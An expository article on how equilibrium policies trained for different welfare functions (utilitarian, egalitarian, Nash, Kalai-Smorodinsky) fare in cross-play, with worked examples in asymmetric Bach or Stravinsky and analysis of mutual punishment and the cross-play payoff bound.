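# Exploitability and robustness when equilibrium policies built for different welfare functions meet

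## Bargaining problems, welfare functions and cross-play

A policy is a complete rule for how one party to an interaction will behave. A robust policy still reaches good results with partners whose designers had a different idea of a fair deal. An exploitable policy lets a partner gain by abandoning the deal that the policy's designer had in mind. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) argues that robust policies tend to be exploitable, because a partner who knows that a policy will accept many different deals has a reason to hold out for its own favorite. The paper concerns machine learning systems that separate companies train and then release into the same environment, but states bargaining over a treaty face the same difficulty, as do litigants who would both save money by settling out of court but cannot agree on the sum.

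### Policies, values and equilibria

Two players interact over many rounds. In each round, each player observes something about the situation, chooses an action and receives a reward that depends on both players' actions. A policy for player i, written π_i, assigns a probability to each available action after every history that player i might have observed. This includes histories that never occur when both players follow their policies, so a policy can contain threats that the player never has to carry out.

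A policy profile π = (π₁, π₂) consists of one policy for each player. Its value to player i is the total reward that player i can expect from it, with later rewards counting for less:

V_i(π) = E_π [ r_i(0) + γ r_i(1) + γ² r_i(2) + … ], where 0 ≤ γ < 1.

The discount factor γ measures patience. A reward of 4 in every round has a total value of 4/(1 − γ), or 100 when γ = 0.96, the discount factor Stastny and colleagues use in most of their experiments. To make such totals easier to compare with single-round payoffs, the examples below multiply them by 1 − γ, which turns the 100 back into an average of 4 per round. They also assume a γ so close to 1 that it hardly matters whether a good round comes early or late.

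A profile is an equilibrium (a Nash equilibrium, in full) if neither player gains by changing policy alone. With −i standing for the other player, the condition is

V_i(π_i, π_−i) ≥ V_i(π_i′, π_−i) for both players and every alternative policy π_i′.

A profile π is Pareto-optimal if no other profile π′ makes one player better off without making the other worse off, so V_i(π′) > V_i(π) implies V_−i(π′) < V_−i(π). Neither equilibrium nor Pareto-optimality implies the other, because equilibrium considers only what a player can gain by changing policy alone, while Pareto-optimality also considers joint changes.

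### Asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky

In the game of Bach or Stravinsky, two people want to go to a concert together. One prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky, but both would rather go together to either concert than go alone to their favorite. Stastny and colleagues use an asymmetric version, in which player 1 gains more from Bach than player 2 does from Stravinsky. Each cell gives player 1's payoff and then player 2's.

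| | Player 2 chooses B | Player 2 chooses S |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses B | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1 chooses S | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both players choosing B is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing S, since a player who switches alone gets 0. In a third equilibrium, player 1 chooses B with probability 2/3 and player 2 chooses B with probability 1/3. They then choose the same concert in only four rounds out of nine and receive average payoffs of about (1.33, 0.67), which is worse for both than coordinating on either concert. With three equilibria, telling a player simply to play an equilibrium is not much use.

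Over many rounds the players can also mix the two good outcomes, by taking turns or by watching the same coin. If they play B together in a share λ of the rounds and S together in the rest, their average payoffs are

(V₁, V₂) = (2 + 2λ, 2 − λ).

As λ runs from 0 to 1, this traces every Pareto-optimal pair of payoffs in the game, from (2, 2) to (4, 1). Every pair can be reached in equilibrium without threats, because in each round each player's action is already the best reply to the other's. Player 1 wants λ to be 1 and player 2 wants it to be 0, but they have no reason, acceptable to both, for choosing one value over another.

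### Four ways to score a deal

A welfare function is meant to supply such a reason. It scores each policy profile by both players' payoffs, and the best profile is the one with the highest score. Most welfare functions need a reference point, the disagreement values d₁ and d₂ that the players get if they fail to reach a deal. In the running game, a mismatch gives both players 0, so d₁ = d₂ = 0.

The utilitarian function is the sum V₁ + V₂. In the running game it equals 4 + λ, so it is highest at λ = 1, where both players always choose B and the payoffs are (4, 1).

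The egalitarian function is the smaller of the two gains, min{V₁ − d₁, V₂ − d₂}. Here that is player 2's payoff, 2 − λ, which equals player 1's only at λ = 0. The function is largest at λ = 0, where both players always choose S and each gets 2.

The Nash function is the product of the gains, (V₁ − d₁)(V₂ − d₂). Here it equals (2 + 2λ)(2 − λ) = 4 + 2λ − 2λ², which peaks at λ = ½. This even mix of the two concerts gives payoffs of (3, 1.5) and a product of 4.5. If the players could not mix, the two concerts would tie, since 4 × 1 = 2 × 2.

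Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed an alternative that gives both players the same fraction of their largest possible gain. In the running game, the largest possible gains are 4 for player 1 and 2 for player 2, so (2 + 2λ)/4 = (2 − λ)/2, and again λ = ½. Stastny and colleagues write the rule as the absolute difference between the ratio of the players' actual gains and the ratio of their largest possible gains. Unlike the other three formulas, this one has to be minimized. At (3, 1.5) both ratios are 2, so the difference is zero.

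*Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, a March 2021 working draft by Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues, had already used this game to distinguish the Nash optimum at (3, 1.5) from the egalitarian optimum at (2, 2). The utilitarian optimum differs from both.

### Why no welfare function has every good property

Economists usually compare these rules by their axioms, which are general properties that a rule for choosing deals either has or lacks. The table below draws on the survey by Kıbrıs (2008), *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*.

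| Property | Utilitarian | Egalitarian | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice in the running game | (4, 1) | (2, 2) | (3, 1.5) | (3, 1.5) |
| Pareto-optimality | yes | weak form only | yes | yes |
| Impartiality | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Scale invariance | no | no | yes | yes |
| Contraction independence | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Individual monotonicity | no | yes | no | yes |
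| Strong monotonicity | no | yes | no | no |

The egalitarian rule is only weakly Pareto-optimal because in some games it selects a deal that could be improved for one player without making the other worse off. Stastny and colleagues fix this by choosing only among Pareto-optimal profiles. Impartiality means that the players' names do not matter.

Scale invariance means that multiplying one player's payoffs by a positive constant does not change which deal the rule selects. If payoffs only represent a person's preferences over gambles, this is a reasonable requirement, because doubling them all represents the same preferences. Doubling player 2's payoffs in the running game makes the game symmetric, with joint Bach paying (4, 2) and joint Stravinsky paying (2, 4). The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules still select the even mix. The egalitarian rule now selects it too, since it gives both players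 3. The utilitarian rule is indifferent, since the payoffs sum to 6 under any mix. The disagreement in the original game between the utilitarian choice of (4, 1) and the egalitarian choice of (2, 2) therefore depends on the assumption that a unit of payoff to player 1 can be weighed against a unit to player 2. Someone who thinks such comparisons are meaningless has little reason to favor either choice.

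The two scale-invariant rules, Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky, still disagree in other games. Kıbrıs gives the example of a negotiation between the European Union and a candidate country over a tariff t between 0 and 1. If the Union's payoff is 1 − t, the candidate's is the square root of t, and both get nothing if the talks fail, the Nash rule sets the tariff at one third, which gives the Union about 0.67 and the candidate about 0.58. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule sets it at about 0.38, which gives each side about 0.62.

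The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules react differently when the set of possible deals shrinks or grows. Contraction independence requires the choice to stay the same if some deals become unavailable but the chosen one does not. Suppose that the concert hall limits Bach to three quarters of the evenings in the running game. The even mix is still possible, and the Nash rule keeps it. But player 1 can now get at most 3.5, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule moves the deal to (2.8, 1.6). Many authors call the axiom independence of irrelevant alternatives, but Thomson (2022), in *On the axiomatic theory of bargaining*, prefers the neutral term because the other name prejudges whether the lost deals matter. He notes that Nash had misgivings about the axiom, and that Luce and Raiffa objected in 1957 that a contraction may favour one party, in which case adjusting the deal seems fair. The limit on Bach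 is such a contraction, since it removes only deals that player 1 liked.

Monotonicity in its strong form requires that new possibilities never hurt anyone. If player 1's payoff from joint Bach rises from 4 to 6 and nothing else changes, the Nash rule moves from (3, 1.5) to (5, 1.25), so player 2 loses. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule moves to about (4.29, 1.43), so player 2 loses there too, though less. Stastny and colleagues credit the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule with "resource monotonicity", which they describe in terms close to the strong form, and on that reading they are wrong. The rule does satisfy individual monotonicity, which means that an expansion cannot hurt a player if it leaves the other player's highest possible payoff unchanged. Here player 2's highest possible payoff is unchanged, and player 1 gains.

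No welfare function satisfies Pareto-optimality, symmetry (a mild form of impartiality), scale invariance, contraction independence and individual monotonicity together. Nash proved in 1950 that only his rule satisfies the first four. Kalai and Smorodinsky proved that only theirs satisfies the first three plus individual monotonicity. A rule with all five properties would have to be both rules at once, and the tariff example shows that they differ. Both proofs assume that the set of feasible payoffs is convex, meaning that the parties can mix deals, as patient players in a repeated game can.

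So a designer has to give up some property, and sensible people disagree about which. The utilitarian rule has the further drawback that it does not depend on the disagreement values, so it can select a deal that leaves one party worse off than no deal.

### What impartiality settles

All four rules are impartial, meaning that swapping the players' payoffs leaves the score unchanged, so (1, 4) is exactly as good as (4, 1). Combined with the assumption that higher payoffs are better, this excludes some deals. Stastny and colleagues give the example of a Bach or Stravinsky game whose two equilibria pay (15, 10) and (1, 11). Both are Pareto-optimal, and player 2 slightly prefers (1, 11). But an impartial rule gives (1, 11) the same score as (11, 1), which is worse for both players than (15, 10). Player 2 can still demand (1, 11) but can't justify it as fair.

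The same test rules out neither joint Bach nor joint Stravinsky in the running game. Swapping (4, 1) gives (1, 4), and neither pair is better than (2, 2) for both players.

Symmetric games are easier. A game is symmetric if the players can attain payoffs (b, a) whenever they can attain (a, b), as in the ordinary Bach or Stravinsky game, with payoffs of (3, 2) and (2, 3). If the players can both see the same fair coin, they can use it to choose the concert and expect 2.5 each. Stastny and colleagues state that all impartial welfare functions recommend this, which needs a small qualification. An impartial function scores (3, 2) and (2, 3) equally, and the coin toss lies halfway between them, so the coin toss can only score lower if the function rewards inequality as such. The sum of squared payoffs does this, since it is 13 at either concert and 12.5 at the coin toss, but few people would defend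 it as a measure of fairness. The utilitarian sum is 5 at either concert and under any mixture of the two, so a utilitarian can accept the coin but has no utilitarian reason to insist on it.

Agreement about welfare helps less without a shared coin. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,535 high-stakes scenarios built around six symmetric two-action games. The sum, the minimum and the Nash product pick out the same best outcomes in 90 per cent of them. The exceptions are all versions of Chicken, where the sum often rates mutual cooperation no higher than an outcome in which one side gives way. The three measures never conflict in Battle of the Sexes, the older name for Bach or Stravinsky, but in a symmetric version they all rate the two concerts equally, so they give the players no basis for choosing between them. Fifteen language models reached a welfare-maximising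 outcome in an average of 47 per cent of the Battle of the Sexes scenarios, against 80 per cent in plain coordination games. Cobben and colleagues left out asymmetric games because, they argue, these mix the strategic problem with differences of role. The 90 per cent figure therefore doesn't show how often welfare functions agree in asymmetric games.

In the running game, tossing a fair coin gives expected payoffs of (3, 1.5), which doesn't resolve the disagreement. An egalitarian would object that player 2 could get 2 instead of 1.5, and a utilitarian would object that the total could be 5 instead of 4.5.

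### Three kinds of difficulty

Stastny and colleagues use "coordination problem" for any game with several Pareto-optimal equilibria in which players who aim for different ones end up at an outcome that is not Pareto-optimal. In a pure coordination problem, the players have identical interests. If both get 1 for matching and 0 for a mismatch, they are indifferent between the matches and only need to choose the same one. They can do this by talking or through a few rounds of trial and error, and a player loses nothing by accepting the other's suggestion.

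The Prisoner's Dilemma is hard for another reason, the temptation to defect. In the version in Stastny and colleagues' draft, mutual cooperation pays (−1, −1), mutual defection pays (−2, −2), and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 0 while the cooperator gets −3. Each player does better by defecting in any single round, whatever the other does, so only the prospect of later rounds can sustain cooperation. There is little dispute about what counts as cooperation, and all four welfare functions select it.

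The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma has other Pareto-optimal equilibria besides full cooperation. For example, patient players could sustain one in which player 1 defects in every fourth round while player 2 keeps cooperating, for average payoffs of (−0.75, −1.5). But both the sum and the minimum of these payoffs are lower than under full cooperation, and the game is symmetric, so player 1 has no impartial argument for receiving the higher payoff.

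A bargaining problem is a game with several Pareto-optimal equilibria over which the players have conflicting preferences. The running game is about as simple as an asymmetric case can be. Neither player gains by deviating from an agreed equilibrium, since a player who causes a mismatch gets 0, and players fail only when they disagree about which equilibrium to play.

### Policies from separate workshops

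The argument about exploitability assumes that the parties have not chosen a welfare function together beforehand, which would have prevented the problem. In the setting of Stastny and colleagues, the parties are principals, such as companies, each of which trains a system offline and then releases it to act on its behalf. They know each other's payoffs but have not agreed on a norm, which is a rule about which behaviour is acceptable, together with a way of responding to breaches. Playing to maximise a particular welfare function is one example. Training in advance resembles a commitment, and the draft by Stastny and colleagues compares it to Thomas Schelling's example of a house buyer whose agent has authority to pay no more than $16,000. This puts the buyer in a strong position unless the seller has made a binding commitment to accept no less than $19,000.

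*Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment*, an essay from the Center on Long-Term Risk, treats the deployment of AI systems as a game in which each principal's move is the agent it deploys. The essay considers two teams that each train a population of agents to behave fairly, with each population settling into an equilibrium that maximises some reasonable welfare function. The agents may still do disastrously when the two populations meet, because they have learned different equilibria. Examining one team's agents on their own would not reveal this problem. In the essay's example, an asymmetric game of Chicken, the players could alternate between the two outcomes, for average payoffs of 1.75 and 0.5, or equalise their payoffs by mixing two outcomes in a ratio of twelve to seven. The player with the greater power to do harm might instead demand more than either arrangement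 gives.

Researchers test whether separately trained policies work together by comparing self-play, in which policies from the same training run play each other, with cross-play, in which policies from different runs do. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the term "cross-play" and studied Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players cannot see their own cards and rely on hints. Agents from a leading training method averaged 23.97 out of 25 in self-play, but only 2.52 when paired with agents from separate runs of the same method. Each pair had developed private conventions, such as a colour hint that meant "discard your first card", that agents from other runs misread.

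Hanabi players, however, all want the same thing, which made a remedy possible. Hu and colleagues illustrate it with two strangers who must pick the same one of ten levers. Nine levers give 1 point for a match and the tenth gives 0.9. Strangers who both try for 1 point match one time in nine, for an average of 0.11, so both do better by picking the 0.9 lever. Their training method, other-play, favours conventions like this, which do not depend on arbitrary labels. It raised the cross-play score in Hanabi from 2.52 to 15.32, and to 22.07 when combined with another training aid. In asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, each player can hope for a better outcome than the even mix and has a respectable principle that supports it, so the even mix may not work as the 0.9 lever does.

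Cross-play can therefore go wrong even among principals who share a standard of fairness, and Stastny and colleagues report cross-play results separately for policies that optimise the same welfare function and policies that optimise different ones. They use the term "normative disagreement" only when the principals trained their policies on inconsistent welfare functions. Suppose principal 1 trains for the highest sum and obtains a policy that always chooses B, while principal 2 trains for the highest minimum and obtains one that always chooses S. In self-play, the first policy would earn (4, 1) and the second (2, 2), and both principals would have good reason to be satisfied. The two policies earn (0, 0) in every round when they are released together.

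## What happens when two such policies meet

The always-B and always-S policies earn nothing together because neither reacts to the other. Many equilibrium policies react when a partner departs from the expected behaviour, because the threat of a reaction deters a selfish partner from deviating. These reactions can do more damage than not reacting at all when the two policies are built on different norms.

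### Expected behaviour, a test and a punishment

Stastny and colleagues define a norm for two players as a list of six items, three for each player:

N = (Π₁^N, Π₂^N, p₁, p₂, Π₁^P, Π₂^P).

The set Π_i^N contains the policies that comply with the norm, p_i is a test for deviations, and the set Π_i^P contains the punishments. The test takes the history h that player i has observed so far and returns True if a deviation has happened and False if not. A policy π_i is compatible with the norm if, after every history,

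π_i(h) = π_i^N(h) when p_i(h) = False, and π_i(h) = π_i^P(h) when p_i(h) = True,

where π_i^N is one of the complying policies and π_i^P is one of the punishments.

In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, both players might cooperate, check whether the partner has ever defected, and if so, punish by defecting from then on. The norm of always choosing B in the running game needs no such threat, because a partner who chooses S against B gets 0 instead of 1. A player can respond to deviations by continuing to choose B, so the punishment is the same as the normal behaviour. The norm of always choosing S works the same way.

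### Why threats can support so many deals

The force of a punishment depends on the minimax value, which is the lowest payoff to which one player can hold another who responds as well as possible. For player i it is

min over a_−i of max over a_i of r_i(a_i, a_−i).

In the running game, player 1's best reply earns 4 if player 2 chooses B and 2 if player 2 chooses S, so player 2 can limit player 1 to a payoff of 2 by choosing S. Player 1 can limit player 2 to a payoff of 1 by choosing B. The minimax values are therefore (2, 1).

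This calculation assumes that the punisher uses a single action. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) point out in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* that random punishments often lower the values. If each player punishes with the probabilities of the running game's third equilibrium, the partner expects the same payoff from either concert, and the minimax values fall to about (1.33, 0.67).

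According to the folk theorem, any feasible pair of average payoffs that gives both players more than their minimax values can arise in equilibrium if the players are patient enough. In one such equilibrium, the players follow an arrangement that produces those payoffs, and if one departs from it, the other plays the minimax action against that player forever. A player who departs may gain in that round but then gets at most the minimax value in every later one, and the later rounds matter more to a patient player.

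The argument also works for foolish arrangements. Suppose that the players mismatch on purpose in a quarter of the rounds, with player 1 at Bach and player 2 at Stravinsky, and divide the other rounds evenly between the two concerts. Their average payoffs are (2.25, 1.125), just above the minimax values of (2, 1). With a discount factor of 0.96, all later rounds together count as much as 24 present ones. Player 1 could gain 2 by joining player 2 at Stravinsky in a mismatch round, but would then lose about 0.25 in each later round, or about 6 in all. Player 2 could gain 1 by deviating and would lose about 3. So neither deviates, although both would be better off without the mismatches. A welfare function rules out such waste, and threats can then enforce whichever deal the function selects.

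This kind of equilibrium does not require that the punisher would want to carry out the threat. Fudenberg and Maskin note that holding someone to the minimax value for ever may hurt the punisher as well. The policies may then fail to be subgame perfect, meaning that after some histories they do not form an equilibrium. In the running game, however, a lone punisher makes no sacrifice. Player 1 punishes by choosing B, and if player 2 gives in and comes to Bach, player 1 gets 4. Player 2 punishes by choosing S, its own favourite. Punishing is the same action here as holding out for a better deal, and it hurts the punisher only when both players do it at once.

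### When another norm looks like cheating

Suppose player 1 has a utilitarian policy that always chooses Bach. Player 2's policy maximises the Nash product by choosing Bach in odd rounds and Stravinsky in even ones. If neither policy punishes, the players both choose Bach in odd rounds and choose differently in even ones, so their average payoffs are (2, 0.5).

Now suppose each policy responds to the first departure from its norm by switching permanently to the minimax action. In round 2, player 2 chooses S, which breaks the utilitarian norm, and player 1 chooses B, which breaks the alternating norm. From round 3 onwards, player 1 chooses B and player 2 chooses S as punishment, and both get nothing.

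The test p_i has only two possible results, so a partner who follows a different but defensible norm fails it just as a cheat would. Stastny and colleagues argue that normative disagreement should get a different response from defection, and in a more complex game one of their trained policies punished a partner for following another impartial welfare function. In Fudenberg and Maskin's proof, players ignore a round in which several of them deviate at once. That rule never applies here because neither policy detects a joint deviation, since only player 2 has deviated under the utilitarian norm and only player 1 under the alternating norm.

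The same problem arises between people. *How Norms Can Generate Conflict* (Winter, Rauhut and Helbing, 2012) distinguishes two kinds of conflict. In the first, people share a norm but disagree about how much self-interest it requires them to give up. The second is between people who hold different norms, and it can occur even if nobody is selfish. The paper uses a version of the ultimatum game in which two people first earn a sum of money. One then proposes how to divide it, and if the other rejects the proposal, both get nothing. In the paper's model, a person who receives a share x but feels entitled to a larger share N values the deal at x − k(N − x), where k measures commitment to the norm. The person accepts only if this value is at least zero, which requires a share of at least kN/(1 + k).

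Suppose the proposer did 80 per cent of the work and thinks that rewards should follow effort, while the responder believes in equal shares. If k is 3 for both, the proposer needs 60 per cent of the money and the responder needs 37.5 per cent, so a deal is possible. If both are more committed to their principles and k is 4, they need 64 and 40 per cent, which add up to more than the whole, so no deal is possible. Winter and colleagues found widespread conflict between norms in their experiment.

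In *Normative conflicts and feuds*, Nikiforakis, Noussair and Wilkening (2012) let participants contribute to a public good and punish one another. When some participants benefited more from the good than others, several rules about how to behave were plausible, and punishment was much more likely to provoke counter-punishment than when everyone benefited equally. The possibility of a feud sustained cooperation, but the cost of feuding cancelled out the gains.

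### Mutual punishment without end

In an appendix, Stastny and colleagues prove that welfare-maximising policies can punish each other permanently. Their Proposition 1 concerns an iterated game, in which the players face the same payoff table every round, and equilibrium profiles that maximise one of two welfare functions, w or w′. It assumes that cross-play between any optimal profile for w and any optimal profile for w′ is Pareto-dominated. It also assumes that each welfare function has a deterministic optimal profile, in which no player chooses at random. Finally, each player's minimax value must be strictly below their payoff from the one of these two profiles they prefer. In the running game, player 1 prefers joint Bach, which gives them a payoff of 4, compared with a minimax value of 2. Player 2 prefers joint Stravinsky, which gives them a payoff of 2, compared with a minimax value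 of 1.

Under these assumptions there are optimal profiles π̃^w and π̃^w′ and a round t such that, for both players,

V_i(t, π̃₁^w, π̃₂^w′) ≤ 1/(1 − γ) × min over a_−i of max over a_i of r_i(a_i, a_−i),

where V_i(t, …) counts only the rewards from round t onwards. On average, then, neither player gets more than the minimax value per round after that point.

The proof begins by adding a trigger to each optimal profile. Player i follows π_i^w until the partner's action first differs from π_−i^w, and from then on plays the minimax action against the partner. Because the original policies are deterministic, a single unexpected action proves a deviation. If they chose actions at random, a player would need a statistical test to distinguish a deviation from chance.

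When both players use policies from the same profile, the trigger never fires, so their payoffs and the welfare score stay the same. The profile also remains an equilibrium, because permanent minimaxing is at least as harsh as any deterministic punishment in the original policy. Against any deterministic policy, a deviator can get at least the minimax value in every later round by choosing the best reply to the partner's next action.

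The proof pairs player 1's policy from one profile with player 2's policy from the other. Together these policies do worse than either profile, so at some point one player, i, must do something that the partner's policy treats as a deviation. The partner then starts to punish, which holds i to at most its minimax value. Since i's preferred profile would give i more, Stastny and colleagues conclude that play cannot be following that profile, so i must eventually detect a deviation and punish too. Once both are punishing, each holds the other to its minimax value, and the inequality follows.

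The step from one punisher to two is a little loose. It compares payoffs from some round onwards with the value of a whole profile, whose best rounds may come early. It also covers only the insisting pairing, in which each player follows the welfare function whose outcome it prefers. A shorter argument avoids both problems. If player 1 never detected a deviation, both players' actions would match π^w in every round, and they would receive π^w's Pareto-optimal payoffs. But the cross-play outcome is Pareto-dominated by assumption, so player 1 must detect a deviation at some point. The same reasoning applies to player 2 and π^w′. The assumption about minimax values is unnecessary in this argument.

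In the insisting pairing of the running game, player 1 chooses Bach (B) and player 2 chooses Stravinsky (S) in round 1. Both triggers fire, but B and S are also the punishments, so neither player's choice changes. In the conceding pairing, each player follows the welfare function whose outcome the other prefers, so player 1 starts with S and player 2 with B. Both triggers fire here too, so the players swap concerts in round 2 and never meet.

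Both pairings give payoffs of (0, 0), although the proposition would allow as much as (2, 1). Player 1 could get 2 by answering player 2's punishment with S, but its policy requires it to stay at Bach and punish player 2. Random punishments are harsher when only one player is punished, but they would do less harm here because the two players would be in the third equilibrium, with average payoffs of about (1.33, 0.67).

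The gap between the proposition's limit and the actual result disappears if either player can refuse to play.

| | Player 2 chooses B | Player 2 chooses S | Player 2 refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses B | 4, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1 chooses S | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1 refuses | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Each player can now hold the other's payoff to zero, so the minimax values fall to (0, 0), and mutual punishment becomes mutual refusal. This failure is more stable than one player being stuck at Bach and the other at Stravinsky, because neither player can gain by changing its action alone, whereas in the Bach–Stravinsky mismatch either could gain by giving in.

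Proposition 1 shows only that such policies exist. Many other policies maximise the same welfare functions without punishing anyone for ever, such as the always-B and alternating policies that averaged (2, 0.5) when they had no triggers. Adding the triggers makes no difference in self-play, so a designer who looks only at self-play scores could not tell the two versions apart. The proposition also does not limit what the players get before round t. Two norms might agree for the first 50 rounds, which carry about 87 per cent of the total weight at a discount factor of 0.96.

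### Punishments that end

Forgiveness seems an obvious remedy, and it can also help make punishment credible. In Fudenberg and Maskin's construction for two-player games, both players respond to any deviation by minimaxing each other for a fixed number of rounds and then return to the original arrangement. Deviating during the punishment restarts it, so players have an incentive to carry it out.

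Suppose the always-B and alternating policies use punishments of this kind, lasting eight rounds, in the game with refusal. Both players choose Bach in round 1, choose differently in round 2, and refuse for the next eight rounds. The cycle then repeats, because the punishment does not resolve the disagreement that caused it. The players coordinate in one round in ten, for average payoffs of (0.4, 0.1).

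Quicker forgiveness helps more, but not enough. *Implicit Negotiation in Repeated Games* (Littman and Stone, 2001) describes a strategy called Godfather. It selects a pair of actions that would give both players more than their security levels, which in two-player games equal the minimax values when punishments can be random. Godfather plays its half of the pair as long as the partner does the same. If the partner deviates, Godfather holds it to its security level in the next round, then forgives as soon as the partner complies. Godfather reached mutual cooperation in all four games tested when paired with a simple learning program that could remember its own last action.

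They also warn that strategies like Godfather can do badly against each other, because each assumes that its partner will adapt. In the original running game, two Godfathers that aimed for different concerts would meet in only three rounds out of eight. They would average about (1.13, 0.56), below their security levels.

### Letters that cross in the post

Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) described this kind of failure in terms of commitment. In his example, a house is worth $20,000 to the buyer, but no price satisfies both the buyer's limit of $16,000 and the seller's minimum of $19,000.

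Schelling imagines a culture in which anyone can make an absolutely binding offer by adding "cross my heart". If both sides know each other's true limits, the first to make such an offer wins, because the other can only accept or refuse. He then has the two sides bargain by letter. A commitment takes effect when its author signs the letter, but the other side learns of it only when the letter arrives. If two letters cross, "both are bound to incompatible positions" and there is no sale. Two companies are in much the same position if each finishes training its system before seeing the other's.

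In Schelling's account, a threat works by deterring, and the person who makes it may not want to carry it out. The triggers in Proposition 1 work this way within their own profile, where they never fire. A partner from another profile may not know about the threat, and its own policy may give it no way to comply.

Schelling also observed that commitments are more convincing when they rest on a principle. A union can hardly persuade anyone that it will insist on a wage of exactly $2.07½, but it can commit itself to profit sharing or cost-of-living increases and let the principle determine the figure. By the same reasoning, a demand is more credible when it follows from a welfare function. This credibility helps against a partner who can still give way, but not against one equally committed to its own principle.

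However, competing commitments need not end in deadlock. Dutta (2023), in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, formalizes Schelling's idea with a model in which conceding is costly and players' demands determine how committed they are. Bargainers who are familiar with each other agree immediately. As the cost of conceding becomes very high, the model predicts a single outcome, the Kalai solution, which divides the gains in fixed proportions and includes the egalitarian rule as a special case. But Dutta's familiar bargainers expect the same equilibrium when they make their demands, and principals who train their policies separately lack this shared expectation.

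## The upper bound on cross-play payoffs

A designer can avoid permanent punishment by leaving the triggers out. Stastny and colleagues also derive a limit on cross-play that holds with or without triggers, because it applies to any two policies that come from equilibrium profiles. Let π^w be an equilibrium profile that maximises the welfare function w, and let π^w′ be one that maximises w′. If player 1 uses its policy from the first and player 2 uses its policy from the second, then, according to their inequality,

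V_i(π₁^w, π₂^w′) ≤ min{V_i(π^w), V_i(π^w′)} for i = 1, 2.

In cross-play, each player gets at most the smaller of its payoffs in the two self-play profiles. In the running example, the payoffs are (4, 1) under the utilitarian profile and (2, 2) under the egalitarian profile, so player 1 gets at most 2 and player 2 at most 1.

Stastny and colleagues argue in a single sentence that if the inequality were false, at least one of the two profiles could not be an equilibrium, since a player would have an incentive to switch policies. Written out in full, this argument needs a further condition about which player follows which welfare function.

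### Cross-play as a deviation

Suppose player 2 uses its policy from π^w′. In self-play, player 1 would use the matching policy, π₁^w′. In cross-play it uses π₁^w, which is just what would happen if player 1 deviated from π^w′ by switching to π₁^w. No deviation from an equilibrium is profitable, so

V₁(π₁^w, π₂^w′) ≤ V₁(π₁^w′, π₂^w′) = V₁(π^w′).

The same cross-play profile can also arise from a deviation by player 2. If the players start from π^w and player 2 switches from π₂^w to π₂^w′, they end up in the same place. Since π^w is an equilibrium too,

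V₂(π₁^w, π₂^w′) ≤ V₂(π₁^w, π₂^w) = V₂(π^w).

Each player therefore gets at most what it would get if both followed its partner's profile. The equilibrium conditions do not limit player 1's payoff to V₁(π^w), its value in its own profile, because moving from π^w to the cross-play profile changes only player 2's policy. The conditions guarantee that player 2 would not gain from this change, but player 1 might.

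The two steps do not depend on the welfare functions, so they also apply to two training runs with the same function. In the symmetric version of Bach or Stravinsky, where the two concerts give payoffs of (3, 2) and (2, 3), two utilitarian runs may converge to different concerts. If player 1 comes from the Bach run and player 2 from the Stravinsky run, neither can get more than 2. The limit still holds if the players can communicate, because messages are further actions and observations, and a policy already specifies what to do after every history.

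V₁(π^w′) is the most that player 1 can get with any policy against π₂^w′, so the difference between this value and player 1's cross-play payoff is what player 1 could gain by adapting perfectly to its partner. When always-B meets always-S in the running game, both players get 0. Player 1 could get 2 by joining its partner at Stravinsky, or player 2 could get 1 by joining player 1 at Bach. If neither player could gain by changing its policy alone, the cross-play profile would itself be an equilibrium.

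### The condition that the paper leaves out

To get from a player's value in its partner's profile to the smaller of its two values, one has to assume that the partner's profile is the one the player likes less:

V₁(π^w) ≥ V₁(π^w′) and V₂(π^w′) ≥ V₂(π^w).

This is the insisting pairing. In the conceding pairing, both of these preferences are reversed, and the equilibrium conditions give only

V_i(π₁^w, π₂^w′) ≤ max{V_i(π^w), V_i(π^w′)} for i = 1, 2.

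If the two profiles are Pareto-optimal and have different payoffs, the one that gives player 1 more must give player 2 less, so every pairing is of one kind or the other.

Stastny and colleagues neither state this condition nor give this derivation. They may have had the insisting pairing in mind, since their proof of Proposition 1, on mutual punishment, refers to each player's "preferred profile". But they state the inequality for any two such profiles.

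The difference matters because principals do not always choose the welfare function that favours them. A company may adopt a principle out of conviction, or because its customers expect it to. Even a company that chose its principle for selfish reasons could concede if it applied that principle to every game. Suppose a utilitarian company and an egalitarian company meet in the running game. If the utilitarian company is player 1, both insist. If they swap roles, the utilitarian company's policy aims for Bach and the egalitarian company's policy aims for Stravinsky, so each aims for the outcome that favours the other company.

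### A game in which the bound fails

Two drivers approach a narrow bridge from opposite ends, and each can either cross or yield. They gain different amounts from crossing first, so the payoffs are asymmetric.

| | Player 2 dares | Player 2 yields |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 dares | 0, 0 | 7, 2 |
| Player 1 yields | 4, 4 | 5, 2.5 |

Player 1 daring and player 2 yielding is an equilibrium, because player 1 would fall from 7 to 5 by yielding and player 2 would fall from 2 to 0 by daring. The reverse is also an equilibrium, because player 1 would fall from 4 to 0 by daring and player 2 would fall from 4 to 2.5 by yielding. A utilitarian designer chooses the first equilibrium because it has the highest sum, 9, and an egalitarian designer chooses the second because it has the highest minimum, 4. Player 1 prefers the utilitarian outcome and player 2 prefers the egalitarian one.

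In the insisting pairing, player 1 has the utilitarian policy and player 2 has the egalitarian one. Both dare, and both get 0. The bound is (min{7, 4}, min{2, 4}) = (4, 2), so both payoffs are well below it.

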